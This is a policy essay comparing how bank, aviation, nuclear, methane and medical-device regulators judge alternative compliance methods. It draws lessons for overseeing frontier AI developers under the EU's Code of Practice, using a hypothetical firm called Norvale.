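Suppose Norvale's framework requires three more months of security work on any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, but does not specify how many attempts the model gets at each task. Norvale's new model solves 46% with one attempt and 57% with five. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, Norvale's managers have a strong reason to choose one attempt, and they could do so without falsifying anything.

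Approving the framework in advance would not solve this problem, since German supervisors approved the banks' models and the estimates were still too low. The AI Office could learn more by watching how developers use their discretion. If Norvale allows five attempts in a quiet year but only one when it is behind its competitors, it is showing the same pattern that exposed the weakly capitalised banks. The Office could also have several teams assess the same model separately, just as banks that share a loan each assess the borrower.

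Interest rates showed how risky banks thought their loans were, because banks set them for business reasons, not for the supervisor. AI developers produce similar evidence. If Norvale tells the AI Office that a model poses moderate risk but forbids its own engineers to run it unsupervised, the Office should ask Norvale to explain the discrepancy.

An output floor for AI would need a different form, because regulators have no standard formula for catastrophic risk and so no figure to take 72.5% of. They could instead require certain safeguards regardless of the developer's own assessment. The Code's Security Goal already works roughly like this, since it sets a minimum kind of attacker that every signatory must plan for.

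The comparison with banking fails because catastrophe estimates are much harder to check against outcomes. Suppose a bank has 10,000 borrowers and estimates a default probability of 0.5% when the truth is 1%. It expects 50 defaults and gets about 100. If defaults were independent, the actual number would typically differ from the expected number by only about seven, so a supervisor could spot the error within a year. In practice it takes longer, because defaults cluster in recessions. But a developer that puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in 10,000, when it is really one in 1,000, will probably see no catastrophe for decades, just as it would if its estimate were right. Even banks' estimates had the largest proportional errors for the borrowers they thought least likely to default.

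A regulator can still check a developer's predictions about more common events. Before testing a model, Norvale could forecast its benchmark scores and how many of 1,000 attempts at misuse would get past its safeguards. The AI Office could then compare the forecasts with the results, much as banking supervisors count trading losses that exceed the predicted limit. If a developer repeatedly underestimated small failures, the regulator would have little reason to trust its predictions about large ones. A good record would be weaker evidence than a bad one, because a catastrophe might happen in a way that none of the smaller tests had measured.

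## How engineering and medical regulators test an alternative

Bank supervisors could check estimates against later defaults, but aviation and nuclear regulators can't wait for accidents, so they have to judge most alternatives in advance. Regulators of methane leaks and medical devices also do this, though the harms are less dramatic. In all four fields the applicant carries the burden of proof and normally needs approval before using its method, unlike a frontier developer that hasn't signed the EU's Code. The fields differ mainly in what the applicant must compare its method with, and each kind of comparison can fail in a different way.

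### European aviation and the purpose of the rule

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes "acceptable means of compliance", which are non-binding methods of meeting the EU's binding aviation rules. According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, an airline that follows one is presumed to comply, and national authorities must respect that presumption. An airline that uses its own method loses the presumption, and EASA's *What are alternative means of compliance (AltMoC)?* tells it that the burden of proof "rests fully with you".

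For example, the binding rule on duty rosters requires an airline to publish them early enough for crews to plan adequate rest, and the acceptable means of compliance is to publish them 14 days ahead. Transport Malta's *Alternative Means of Compliance (EASA IRs AltMoCs)* lists an approved alternative on this subject. An airline might, for instance, propose to publish rosters only seven days ahead but fix everyone's days off a month ahead. It would have to show that crews could still plan adequate rest, but not that seven days' notice is as good as 14.

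Britain kept the European rules when it left the EU. Under the UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.120 Means of compliance*, a certified operator must get approval before using an alternative method. It must send the authority a full description of the method, any changes to its manuals and an assessment demonstrating that the method meets the rules. The authority must evaluate all proposals consistently and, under the UK CAA's *ARO.GEN.120 Means of compliance*, must have procedures for limiting, changing or revoking an approval if the method turns out not to comply. If Norvale had been an airline, it could not have relied on its traffic cap until an official had examined the door records.

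In the EU, national authorities give most of these approvals and then notify EASA. According to CAA Poland's *Alternative Means of Compliance*, EASA may then publish a positive assessment, recommend further work or recommend that the country revoke the approval immediately. This gives a second authority a chance to catch a lenient decision, although the airline may already be using the method.

An approval covers only the airline that applied, so a competitor that wants to use the same method needs its own. After consultation, however, EASA can propose a good alternative as a new acceptable means, which everyone may then use. EASA also keeps a public list of the alternatives that national authorities have reported. The list is of limited use because EASA does not vouch for its accuracy and refers readers to the national authority for details. There appears to be no study of whether airlines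 that use alternatives are less safe. Many alternatives concern things like rosters and training, where a small loss of safety would hardly show in accident figures.

### American aviation and compensating factors

The American test is in one respect more permissive than the European one, which requires an airline to meet the rule by another method. Under 14 CFR 21.21, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify an aircraft that fails an airworthiness requirement if other factors compensate and provide "an equivalent level of safety". A similar provision for aircraft equipment, *§ 21.618* (reproduced by CustomsMobile), requires the manufacturer to show what the compensating factors are.

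The FAA publishes its findings, including one from 1998 for the Cirrus SR20, a four-seat propeller aircraft. The rules for small single-engine aircraft required the manufacturer to show either that the aircraft resisted spinning or that a pilot could recover from a one-turn spin within one further turn. Cirrus asked the FAA to accept two features instead. It had reshaped the leading edge of the outer wing, which kept the ailerons working after the inner wing stalled and made a spin less likely. It had also installed a rocket-launched parachute that could lower the whole aircraft to the ground.

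The case for equivalence starts from the purpose of the spin rule, which is to prevent deaths after a pilot loses control at low speed. Most fatal spins begin too close to the ground for any pilot to recover, so an aircraft that recovers well saves few lives. A wing that prevents spins helps at any height. The parachute helps only higher up, because the aircraft lost about 920 feet in tests when it was deployed from a spin. At those heights, it helps even when the pilot would have used the controls wrongly. The FAA accepted the wing and parachute together, and the flight manual names the parachute as the only approved way to recover from a spin.

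For roughly a decade, the fatal accident rate of Cirrus aircraft was no better than that of light aircraft in general, partly because pilots in trouble did not pull the parachute handle. The rate improved after the manufacturer and the owners' association began teaching pilots to use the parachute early instead of as a last resort. The FAA had compared two sets of equipment, but the safety of the alternative depended heavily on how pilots used it.

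Each finding applies to one design, so the FAA may have to answer the same question repeatedly. AIN's *faa high altitude airports* reports that every manufacturer seeking to certify a cabin pressurisation system for airports at or above 8,000 feet needed its own finding until the FAA proposed changing the rule. The FAA has also tried to reduce the work with its *List of Part 25 Rules with ARAC Recommendations*, which identifies rules for which applicants may support their requests with an expert committee's existing recommendations. Its *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* (2002) added an equivalence route to the fuel tank evaluation requirements after the FAA noticed they had none.

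For commercial space launches, the FAA demands stronger proof and does not allow alternatives to some requirements. Under *§ 450.37* (CustomsMobile), an applicant must "clearly and convincingly" demonstrate that its approach is equivalently safe. The applicant can propose another way to stay within the limits on public risk, but it cannot use this route to change those limits or certain other core safety criteria.

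### Nuclear power and one in a million

American nuclear plants must follow detailed engineering codes for tasks such as inspecting pipes and testing valves. Under 10 CFR 50.55a(z), a plant may use an alternative if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorises it beforehand. The applicant must show either that the alternative provides "an acceptable level of quality and safety", or that following the code would cause hardship or unusual difficulty "without a compensating increase" in quality and safety. These two grounds have been the same since 1971, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

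A plant making the hardship argument need not claim that its alternative is as good as what the code requires. Suppose a code requires engineers to inspect a weld that they can reach only by working for hours in a radioactive area. If the inspection would reveal little, the plant may ask to examine similar welds elsewhere, arguing that the difference between the two inspections does not justify the workers' exposure. The NRC publishes its reasons in a safety evaluation, apart from confidential details, so other plants can see which arguments it accepted.

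The NRC has a numerical test for wider changes to the conditions under which it licensed a plant. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, its January 2018 guide, uses two figures from a plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of many equipment failures and human errors. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that would severely damage the fuel. Large early release frequency is the same estimate for accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could get to safety.

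| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | It considers the change without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | It considers the change only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | It would not normally consider the change |

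The limits for large early releases are ten times lower, and a change has to satisfy both sets.

Suppose a plant wants to test its emergency generators every two months instead of every month. The generators matter when the outside power supply fails, which happens once in 20 years. The chance that they all fail to start is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the crew then fails to restore power in time is 1 in 20. The frequency of core damage by this route is therefore

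0.05 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0000025 a year.

With less frequent tests, faults stay hidden for longer, and the chance that the generators fail rises to 1.2 in 1,000. The accident frequency rises to 0.000003 a year. That increase of 0.0000005, or one in two million, is below the lowest threshold. If one in ten of these accidents caused a large early release, the frequency of those releases would rise by one in 20 million a year, which is also below its threshold.

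The NRC would then ask how much the result depends on the assumptions. The crew's failure rate is the weakest of these, because engineers disagree about how to model people under stress. If the crew failed one time in five, the increase would be four times as large, or one in 500,000, and the plant would have to show that its total core damage frequency is below one in 10,000. It would also have to track such changes, because ten that are each too small to matter could add up to a significant increase in risk.

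These thresholds do sometimes lead regulators to refuse a request. EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* quotes the NRC's refusal to give Duke, an electricity company, two more years to comply with a fire protection standard. The added risk was about four times the largest acceptable increase for a plant with a very low total risk, and 40 times the largest acceptable increase for a plant with a high total risk.

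The NRC requires plants to preserve "defence in depth" as well as pass the numerical test. This means having several layers of protection that do not all depend on the same thing. The NRC adds this requirement because a risk assessment includes only the failures that analysts thought of, and it acknowledges that they cannot currently quantify some influences, such as how well a plant's organisation performs. One of the seven considerations in the guide is that a plant should not rely too heavily on procedures and training to make up for weaker equipment.

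An episode at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows why the extra requirement matters. In 2001 the NRC wanted certain plants to check for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. It let Davis-Besse run about six weeks past the deadline, relying partly on a risk estimate and on the approach in this guide. When workers inspected the lid in March 2002, they found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining, which held, to contain the reactor's pressure. Officials had been thinking about cracked nozzles, but the worst damage was to the lid itself. The Government Accountability Office later criticised the NRC's risk estimate and pointed out that the guide was meant for licence changes, not for deciding whether a plant should shut down.

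Operating experience cannot confirm an estimated risk increase as small as the one in the example. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors had a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year, the country would expect about one core damage accident a century. Testing generators less often at every plant would add one more about every 21,000 years. The absence of accidents is therefore evidence that the fleet is safe, but it is almost no evidence that the NRC judged any particular alternative correctly.

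The NRC now wants to rely more on risk figures. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, July 2026) describes its proposal, which follows an executive order of May 2025. Plants could request alternatives to any requirement in section 50.55a, not only to some of its paragraphs. They could also use risk figures to show that a change is too minor to need approval, provided that the change preserves defence in depth and safety margins and that the NRC has accepted their risk model in an earlier application.

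At present, a plant generally needs the NRC's permission to replace a method of analysis used in its safety case, unless the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. Under a further proposed change, the NRC could instead approve the plant's programme for checking its computer models, and the plant could then adopt new methods that passed those checks. This would let plants use better simulations sooner. But a plant that saves money by finding a smaller risk has much the same incentive to underestimate risk as the banks whose approved models produced estimates that were too low.

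The proposal was not yet final in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different, narrower rule as the first major change to reactor regulation that the NRC had completed under the order.

### Methane leaks and an agreed exchange rate

Oil and gas wells leak methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Under a rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in March 2024, inspectors normally look for leaks with an infrared camera, twice a year at some well sites and every quarter at others. An aircraft or a fixed sensor can check sites much more often but may miss small leaks that the camera would find, so comparing the instruments' sensitivity alone doesn't show which approach prevents more pollution.

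*A methane emissions reduction equivalence framework for alternative leak detection and repair programs* (Fox, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing whole programmes, including how often surveys take place and how quickly repairs follow. The framework has five stages and combines three kinds of evidence. In controlled tests, researchers release known amounts of gas to measure what the instrument can detect. A simulation then uses those results to predict how much methane would escape under the alternative and standard programmes. Field trials check whether the predictions hold at real sites.

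A small calculation shows why the simulation is needed. Suppose 100 leaks start at random times during a year, 90 of them releasing 0.1 kg an hour and ten releasing much more, and each is repaired as soon as it is found. A camera crew visits every six months and finds every leak, so the average leak lasts three months. An aircraft flies over every two months but detects only leaks of at least 5 kg an hour. The leaks it detects last one month on average, and the rest continue until the end of the year.

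| Size of the ten largest leaks | Methane lost with the camera | Methane lost with the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg an hour | 239 tonnes | 112 tonnes |
| 2 kg an hour | 64 tonnes | 127 tonnes |

In the first field, the aircraft misses 90% of the leaks, but losses are still half what they are with the camera, because a few large leaks account for most of the gas. In the second, it detects none, and losses are twice what they are with the camera. The result for the same aircraft on the same schedule therefore depends on the leak sizes the simulation assumes.

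Under its earlier procedure, the EPA decided each such comparison separately. The text at eCFR requires the agency to give public notice and an opportunity for a hearing, then evaluate the instrument, the monitoring frequency, the definition of a leak and the repair requirements. In 2024 the agency instead used simulations to set survey frequencies in advance, with less sensitive methods used more often. CustomsMobile's *Table 2 to Subpart OOOOb of Part 60* gives the frequencies for sites that would otherwise need a camera survey twice a year. A method that can detect leaks of 1 kg an hour or less can also be used twice a year, while one that can detect leaks only down to 2 kg an hour must be used three times. Some less sensitive methods also require a yearly camera survey.

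This leaves a company with a new sensor much less to prove. It has to demonstrate how small a leak the sensor can reliably detect, and the table supplies the rest. The sensor's maker can apply, as well as the oil company that wants to use it, so one application can serve many operators. If the EPA has not decided within 270 days, the method gains conditional approval. J. J. Keller's *What are my additional recordkeeping and reporting requirements* lists the records operators must then keep, including the date of each survey, the technology used, its detection threshold and the results.

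EPA's *Oil and Gas Alternative Test Methods* lists 16 methods that the agency approved between January and October 2025, with a public approval letter and a full description of each. Fifteen are for routine surveys, and seven of those can detect leaks below 1 kg an hour. A competitor can read exactly what the EPA accepted, whereas an airline can learn less from EASA's list. The approvals are evidence that the instruments work, but they don't establish that the fields using them now leak less.

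The route was still in force in early December 2026, although the rule around it is changing. In April, the EPA completed narrow amendments that mainly concern flaring and vent gas monitoring (govinfo, 2026). On 27 October, it proposed a much broader revision, according to its *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2026). None of the five main changes listed in the EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) concerns the alternative methods. One would abolish the Super Emitter Program, under which certified outsiders report very large leaks. The EPA had approved the sixteenth method for that program. Another would create new categories of well site with their own standards. If that changes how often some sites need a camera survey, the EPA may have to recalculate the exchange rate for them. Comments are due by 18 December, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window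 on methane emissions proposal* (2026).

### Medical devices and their ancestors

Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks most makers of moderate-risk medical devices to name a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the maker must provide data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. Laboratory tests are often enough, and many applications include no clinical trial.

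The maker cannot sell the device until the FDA clears it, and the FDA publishes its decisions, usually with a summary of the comparison. The highest-risk devices generally need premarket approval instead, which requires the maker to provide direct evidence that the device is safe and effective.

The law dates from 1976, when thousands of devices were already on sale. Congress let new versions onto the market on the basis of a comparison with the old ones, most of which the FDA had never assessed. Once cleared, a device can serve as the predicate against which the next is compared. After several generations, a product may no longer resemble the original device, which may itself never have had a proper trial.

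The comparisons can drift even if every one of them is reasonable. Suppose 5% of patients with a certain implant need a second operation within five years. A new version causes up to a tenth more failures than its predecessor, a difference too small for the usual tests to detect. After one generation the rate is 5.5%. After eight it is 5% × 1.1⁸, or about 10.7%, and no single comparison has revealed a problem. (The EU Code's rule on reference models probably prevents this kind of drift.)

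DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, shows how long chains of predicates can become. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its chain back through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy had combined features from different ancestors, and the FDA cleared the result without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British records showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

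A predicate can also fail after devices cleared by comparison with it are on sale. Boston Scientific withdrew its ProteGen sling, a mesh for treating incontinence, in 1999, but products whose makers had cited it as a predicate stayed on the market. Makers can even cite a device after its manufacturer has recalled it, because the law excludes only predicates that the FDA itself removed from the market or that a court found to be in violation.

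In 2011 the Institute of Medicine reviewed the 510(k) process at the FDA's request. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that 510(k) clearance could not become a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as the test was similarity to an earlier device. It recommended replacing the process instead of repairing it further. The committee objected that clearance provided little evidence about whether a device was safe, but it did not claim that devices on the market were generally unsafe.

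*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious, where the device could cause serious injury or death. Eighty of the recalled devices (71%) had come through 510(k), and 21 (19%) had gone through the stricter premarket approval route. But the FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year under 510(k) and grants premarket approval to only a few dozen. Over five years, that might mean 15,000 clearances and 200 approvals, so serious recalls would amount to about 0.5% of clearances and 10% of approvals. The comparison is crude, since premarket approval is for riskier products and many recalled devices entered the market before 2005. The study shows that many devices that could seriously injure or kill people had never undergone the fuller review, but it can't show that 510(k) makes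 a device more dangerous.

Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) avoided much of this problem by comparing 510(k) devices with each other. In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance*, they examined about 35,000 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, of which about 11% were later recalled. Devices were more likely to be recalled if their predicates had worse recall records. Flaws may pass from one generation to the next, but some types of device are also harder to make safely, so their predicates and descendants would both have more recalls even if no flaw were inherited.

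The FDA rejected the Institute of Medicine's main recommendation within hours. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said the agency did not believe it should eliminate the 510(k) process but was open to improving it. In 2018 the FDA disclosed that almost a fifth of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and it considered publishing a list of devices cleared this way to push makers towards newer predicates. In draft guidance of September 2023, it advised makers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. That advice addresses the weakness that Everhart and colleagues studied, but it is not binding, and a maker that ignores it may still have a legal right to clearance.

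In 2019, the FDA made a more fundamental change by letting makers of some well-understood devices meet its published performance criteria instead of testing the device directly against a predicate. If the criteria are sound, eight generations of small losses cannot accumulate unnoticed, because every generation has to pass the same test.

American courts give FDA clearance less weight than premarket approval when a device injures someone. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue the maker of a cleared pacemaker, partly because the FDA had reviewed its equivalence to an existing device, not its safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked similar claims over a device with premarket approval. A maker that chooses clearance, the easier test, therefore keeps more of the liability if the FDA's judgement proves wrong.

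### How each kind of test fails

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Methane | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant compares its method with | The purpose of a rule, or the safety it provides | Criteria for quality and safety, often with numerical limits on risk | A simulated survey programme | An earlier product |
| Main evidence | Engineering analysis, tests and procedures | Engineering analysis and a risk model | Controlled tests of the instrument | Laboratory tests, sometimes clinical data |
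| Approval before use? | Yes, for certified operators and aircraft designs | Yes, with exceptions for minor changes | Yes, or conditional approval after 270 days | Yes |
| What the authority publishes | A short list in Europe, reasoned findings in the US | Reasoned evaluations | Approval letters and full methods | Decisions, usually with summaries |
| Known results | Few studies; mixed for the Cirrus parachute | Too few accidents to judge | Instruments work; effect on leaks unclear | Many recalls; cause disputed |

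A test based on a stated objective can accommodate methods that nobody foresaw, such as a parachute in place of spin recovery. But the outcome depends on the examiner. Two competent officials could disagree about whether seven days' notice lets a pilot plan enough rest, and neither could prove the other wrong. An airline might also get approval more easily in a country whose authority is short of staff or keen to keep the airline's business, which is presumably why EASA checks national authorities' approvals.

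Numerical limits make decisions more consistent, but they shift disputes to the assumptions in the risk model. An applicant that misses a limit can look for a more favourable assumption, and one that meets it may stop looking for dangers the model omits, such as the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. Applicants can also easily split a large change into small ones that each meet the limit, unless somebody keeps a running total.

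Simulation can assess trade-offs that a simple comparison cannot, such as using a less sensitive instrument but inspecting more often. It fails when its inputs don't match real conditions. An exchange rate based on fields with a few enormous leaks will be too generous to aircraft in fields without them, and it may go out of date as companies repair the largest leaks. Because the EPA applies one table to many sites, a mistake in the table would affect all of them. The agency could find such a mistake by sending camera crews to a random sample of sites that rely on other methods.

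Comparing a new product with an earlier one is the easiest test because nobody has to define what "safe" means. Without that definition, the test can't detect a flaw that both products share. The result is only as good as the reference product, and it becomes less reliable if each new product serves as the reference for the next.

Some regulators reduce these weaknesses by combining tests. The NRC requires several layers of protection as well as a low risk estimate, so an error in the risk model won't necessarily lead to disaster. The FAA lets launch companies argue for new methods but keeps fixed limits on public risk. Both arrangements are more burdensome for applicants than a single test, and both require the regulator to know which outcomes it won't compromise on.

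## Whether a choice of routes leads firms to better methods

A regulator can judge only the alternatives that firms propose, and firms mostly propose the ones that save them money. Studies of power stations and medical devices suggest that letting firms choose their methods tends to make compliance cheaper. This choice makes people safer only if regulators can recognise weak methods and firms benefit from using strong ones.

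### Rules, standards and safe harbours

Legal scholars call a precise command, such as "two employees must approve every access to the weights", a rule, and a general one, such as "protect the weights adequately", a standard. Standards in this sense are different from the technical standards that European bodies write. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. A rule usually costs more to create because the authority has to work out the details in advance, while a standard costs more to use because each firm must work out what it means before acting and a judge must do so again afterwards.

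Rules are therefore most worthwhile when many firms will use them. If a detailed rule costs €6 million to write and saves each firm €500,000 in legal and technical advice, it saves money overall once more than 12 firms rely on it. Few companies train models with systemic risk, and a rule for them may need rewriting within a year or two. But Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can learn what it requires cheaply, which favours rules even in a small industry.

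An authority can also specify a result instead of a method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) reports on a workshop where officials from a dozen American agencies discussed this approach with academics. A railway regulator might require companies to stop trackside plants from obstructing visibility, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both rules let the company choose between mowing and weedkiller, but an inspector can check the second just by measuring the distance.

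Some participants favoured combining the two approaches by prescribing a design and letting firms opt out if they could show comparable performance. They expected opting out to work best where an inspector can measure the result, as with smoke from a chimney. For rare disasters, the firm has to predict the result, and one participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models too favourably. Banks that underreported their risk may be an example. Others pointed out that small firms may prefer to be told what to do, and that voluntary codes sometimes become the prescriptive rules they were supposed to replace.

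These were the opinions of experienced people, not research findings. Coglianese and colleagues searched for a systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of regulation and found none. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese 2017) still warned regulators not to treat the approach as a panacea.

A safe harbour combines a rule for the conduct it protects with a standard for everything else. *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse, 2016) contrasts it with a "sure shipwreck", which specifies conduct that is certainly illegal. Suppose that under a vague duty a cautious developer would spend €30 million on security and a careless one €10 million. If a safe harbour then protects anyone who spends €20 million, the careless developer has a reason to spend more and the cautious one can save €10 million at no legal risk, so both move to €20 million. A sure shipwreck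 that made any spending below €15 million illegal would push the careless developer to spend more but give the cautious one no new reason to spend less.

In her later work *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, Morse (2025) argues that a safe harbour can harm people outside it, because others may treat their conduct as illegal even though the law does not. She thinks this is especially likely when intermediaries apply the rule, since they dislike uncertainty and the cost of checking. Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) gives her example of E-Verify, an American system for confirming that a new employee may work legally. Someone outside that safe harbour may still prove their right to work in another way, perhaps with a green card, but an employer might prefer not to check. A hospital buying an AI service could likewise insist on a supplier that has signed the EU's Code. A developer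 that had not signed would then lose the sale even if the AI Office was entirely satisfied with its methods.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that frontier AI regulation start mainly with principles under close oversight, then add more specific rules over time while regulators build up their own expertise. The right level of detail can differ between requirements, and the paper applies its approach separately to nine safety practices, including model evaluations and the security of model weights.

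In giving this advice, Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve these practices but have incentives that conflict with the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They concede that if these assumptions are wrong, more rules might be better from the start.

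The assumption about assessment seems the most doubtful. An official who doesn't know enough to write a rule on insider theft may not know enough to judge Norvale's traffic cap either. The official can at least require Norvale to supply the evidence, but how much that helps depends on what the evidence costs to produce and how often it exposes a bad method.

### A small model of the firm's choice

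Norvale can follow the code, use an alternative that is safer than the code, or use one that is weaker. Call the cost of following the code C, the cost of the better alternative A and the cost of the weak one W. Either alternative also requires proof, which costs P and includes evidence, lawyers, officials' questions and any delay. If Norvale uses the weak method, the regulator detects this with probability q and imposes a penalty F, which includes the cost of replacing the method. The expected costs are:

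- Code: C
- Better alternative: A + P
- Weak alternative: W + P + qF

Norvale chooses the cheapest option. It prefers the better alternative to the code when P < C − A, meaning that proof costs less than the method saves. It prefers the weak alternative to the better one when qF < A − W, meaning that the expected penalty is less than the extra cost of the better one. The cost of proof does not affect this comparison because Norvale pays it either way. The weak alternative is also cheaper than the code when P + qF < C − W. Norvale follows the code if neither alternative is cheaper.

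Suppose following the code costs €10 million because two-person approval wastes engineers' time. The better alternative, a traffic cap with a well-guarded machine hall, costs €6 million. The weak alternative, the cap without the guards, costs €2 million. The penalty is €40 million. The table shows Norvale's cheapest route and the expected cost of that route in millions of euros.

| Cost of proof | 5% chance of detection | 8% chance of detection | 20% chance of detection |
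|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak, 5 | Weak, 6.2 | Better, 7 |
| 3 | Weak, 7 | Weak, 8.2 | Better, 9 |
| 5 | Weak, 9 | Code, 10 | Code, 10 |
| 7 | Code, 10 | Code, 10 | Code, 10 |

With these figures, Norvale never chooses the better method if the chance of detection is below 10%, however cheap the proof. Above 10%, it never chooses the weak method, and it chooses the better one if proof is cheap enough. Demanding more paperwork is a poor substitute for detection because it can make the better method too expensive while the weak one still saves money. When the chance of detection is 5% and proof costs €5 million, the better method costs €11 million, which is more than following the code, while the weak one costs €9 million, which is less, so Norvale chooses the weak one.

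A well-chosen test can improve both figures. Suppose the regulator replaces the €5 million written case with a €1 million mock theft that exposes the weak method half the time. The weak method's expected cost rises from €9 million to €23 million and the better method's falls from €11 million to €7 million, so Norvale switches to the better one.

Very large fines could compensate for poor detection. At the AI Act's ceiling of €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, even a 1% chance of detection would mean an expected fine of €15 million, enough to deter use of the weak method here. But the Commission may never impose a fine near the ceiling, and a weak safeguard that let Norvale release a model three months early could be worth far more than the few million euros in this example. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos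 also doubts that the fines will deter developers whose spending already far exceeds their revenue.

Mistaken rejections can also discourage better methods. If the regulator wrongly rejects one good method in five, and Norvale must then pay for the code as well, the expected cost of the better alternative, including €3 million of proof, rises from €9 million to €11 million. Norvale would then do better to follow the code from the start. A regulator that wants better methods must therefore avoid being too strict as well as too lenient.

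The model also shows that an alternative route allows better methods but mainly encourages cheaper ones, however good the regulator's judgement. Suppose a third method is much safer than the code but costs €12 million. Norvale will not offer it, even if proof is free, unless customers, insurers or the threat of lawsuits make the extra safety worth €2 million to the company.

Real firms are less calculating than the model assumes. Some that use a weak method believe it is a good one, so the expected penalty does not deter them. The model also assumes that a firm on the recognised route actually follows the code.

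### What inventors did when the rules changed

American coal-fired power stations offer a partial test of the model. From the late 1970s, most new ones had to use machines called scrubbers to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust gas. Congress chose this rule partly to protect miners in regions with high-sulphur coal, since power companies could otherwise have switched to cleaner coal. In 1990 Congress replaced the requirement with tradable permits. From 1995, the dirtiest stations needed a permit for each ton they emitted, but they could cut emissions however they liked and sell spare permits.

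Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, found that scrubber patents had peaked before permit trading began, although economists had expected this freedom to produce more inventions. To measure the inventions' effects, he combined patent counts with data on 180 scrubbers, giving less weight to old patents and allowing time for new ones to spread. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but had almost no effect on how much sulphur dioxide they removed. Patents from the 1990s lowered running costs and also improved removal, by about 1.6% for each year's patents. The result held when Popp assumed that ideas spread very slowly, which gave the old patents more time to show an effect.

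Scrubber removal rates show the same pattern. Under the 90% rule, 44% of new scrubbers removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more. Many of the rest were at stations that qualified for a lower target. After 1990, 73% of new scrubbers removed at least 95%.

Scrubber makers already had some freedom to choose a method under the old rule, so that freedom alone does not explain the later improvement. The old rule fixed a result and left engineers to find the cheapest machine that achieved it, and they did not go beyond the required result. The permits added a reward for every extra ton removed. Like the old rule, an equivalence route for frontier AI offers no such reward, because a developer whose method stops twice as many attacks as the code's gets no more legal credit than one whose method just matches it.

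Firms also used much of their new freedom in ways that required no invention. Popp cites an estimate that 54.9% of the cuts in 1995 came from switching fuels, such as to low-sulphur coal, which cheaper rail freight had made more affordable. This was a good way to reduce pollution, but it shows that firms with a free choice may pick an existing method instead of developing a new one.

Other researchers put more weight on how much the law requires. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) used patents, conference papers, cost data and interviews to conclude that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated invention in sulphur control. The number of American scrubber suppliers grew from one to sixteen in the 1970s, when strict limits guaranteed them customers. The paper also describes the legal scholar David Driesen's objection to the usual case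 for emissions trading. Trading gives firms that can cut pollution cheaply a reason to do more than the law requires, but it lets firms with higher costs buy permits and do less, which weakens their reason to invent.

Legal Planet's *Pollution Markets Haven't Stimulated Innovation* (2012) summarises a later study by Taylor, which found that two American trading programmes had not stimulated innovation and might have slowed it. Permits were cheaper than analysts had expected. Europe's carbon market seems to have done better. Calel's *Adopt or Innovate* (2020) found that it increased low-carbon patenting and research spending among the British firms it regulated, though it did not necessarily make their output less carbon-intensive in the short term. Calel contrasts this with earlier trading programmes, which mainly led firms to adopt existing technology.

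These studies disagree about whether flexible rules encourage invention, and none of them isolates the effect of an equivalence clause. Their findings are easier to reconcile if invention depends mainly on what a firm gains from an improvement. A demanding target or a high price on pollution gives firms a reason to invent, which they lack when they can choose their method but the target is easy.

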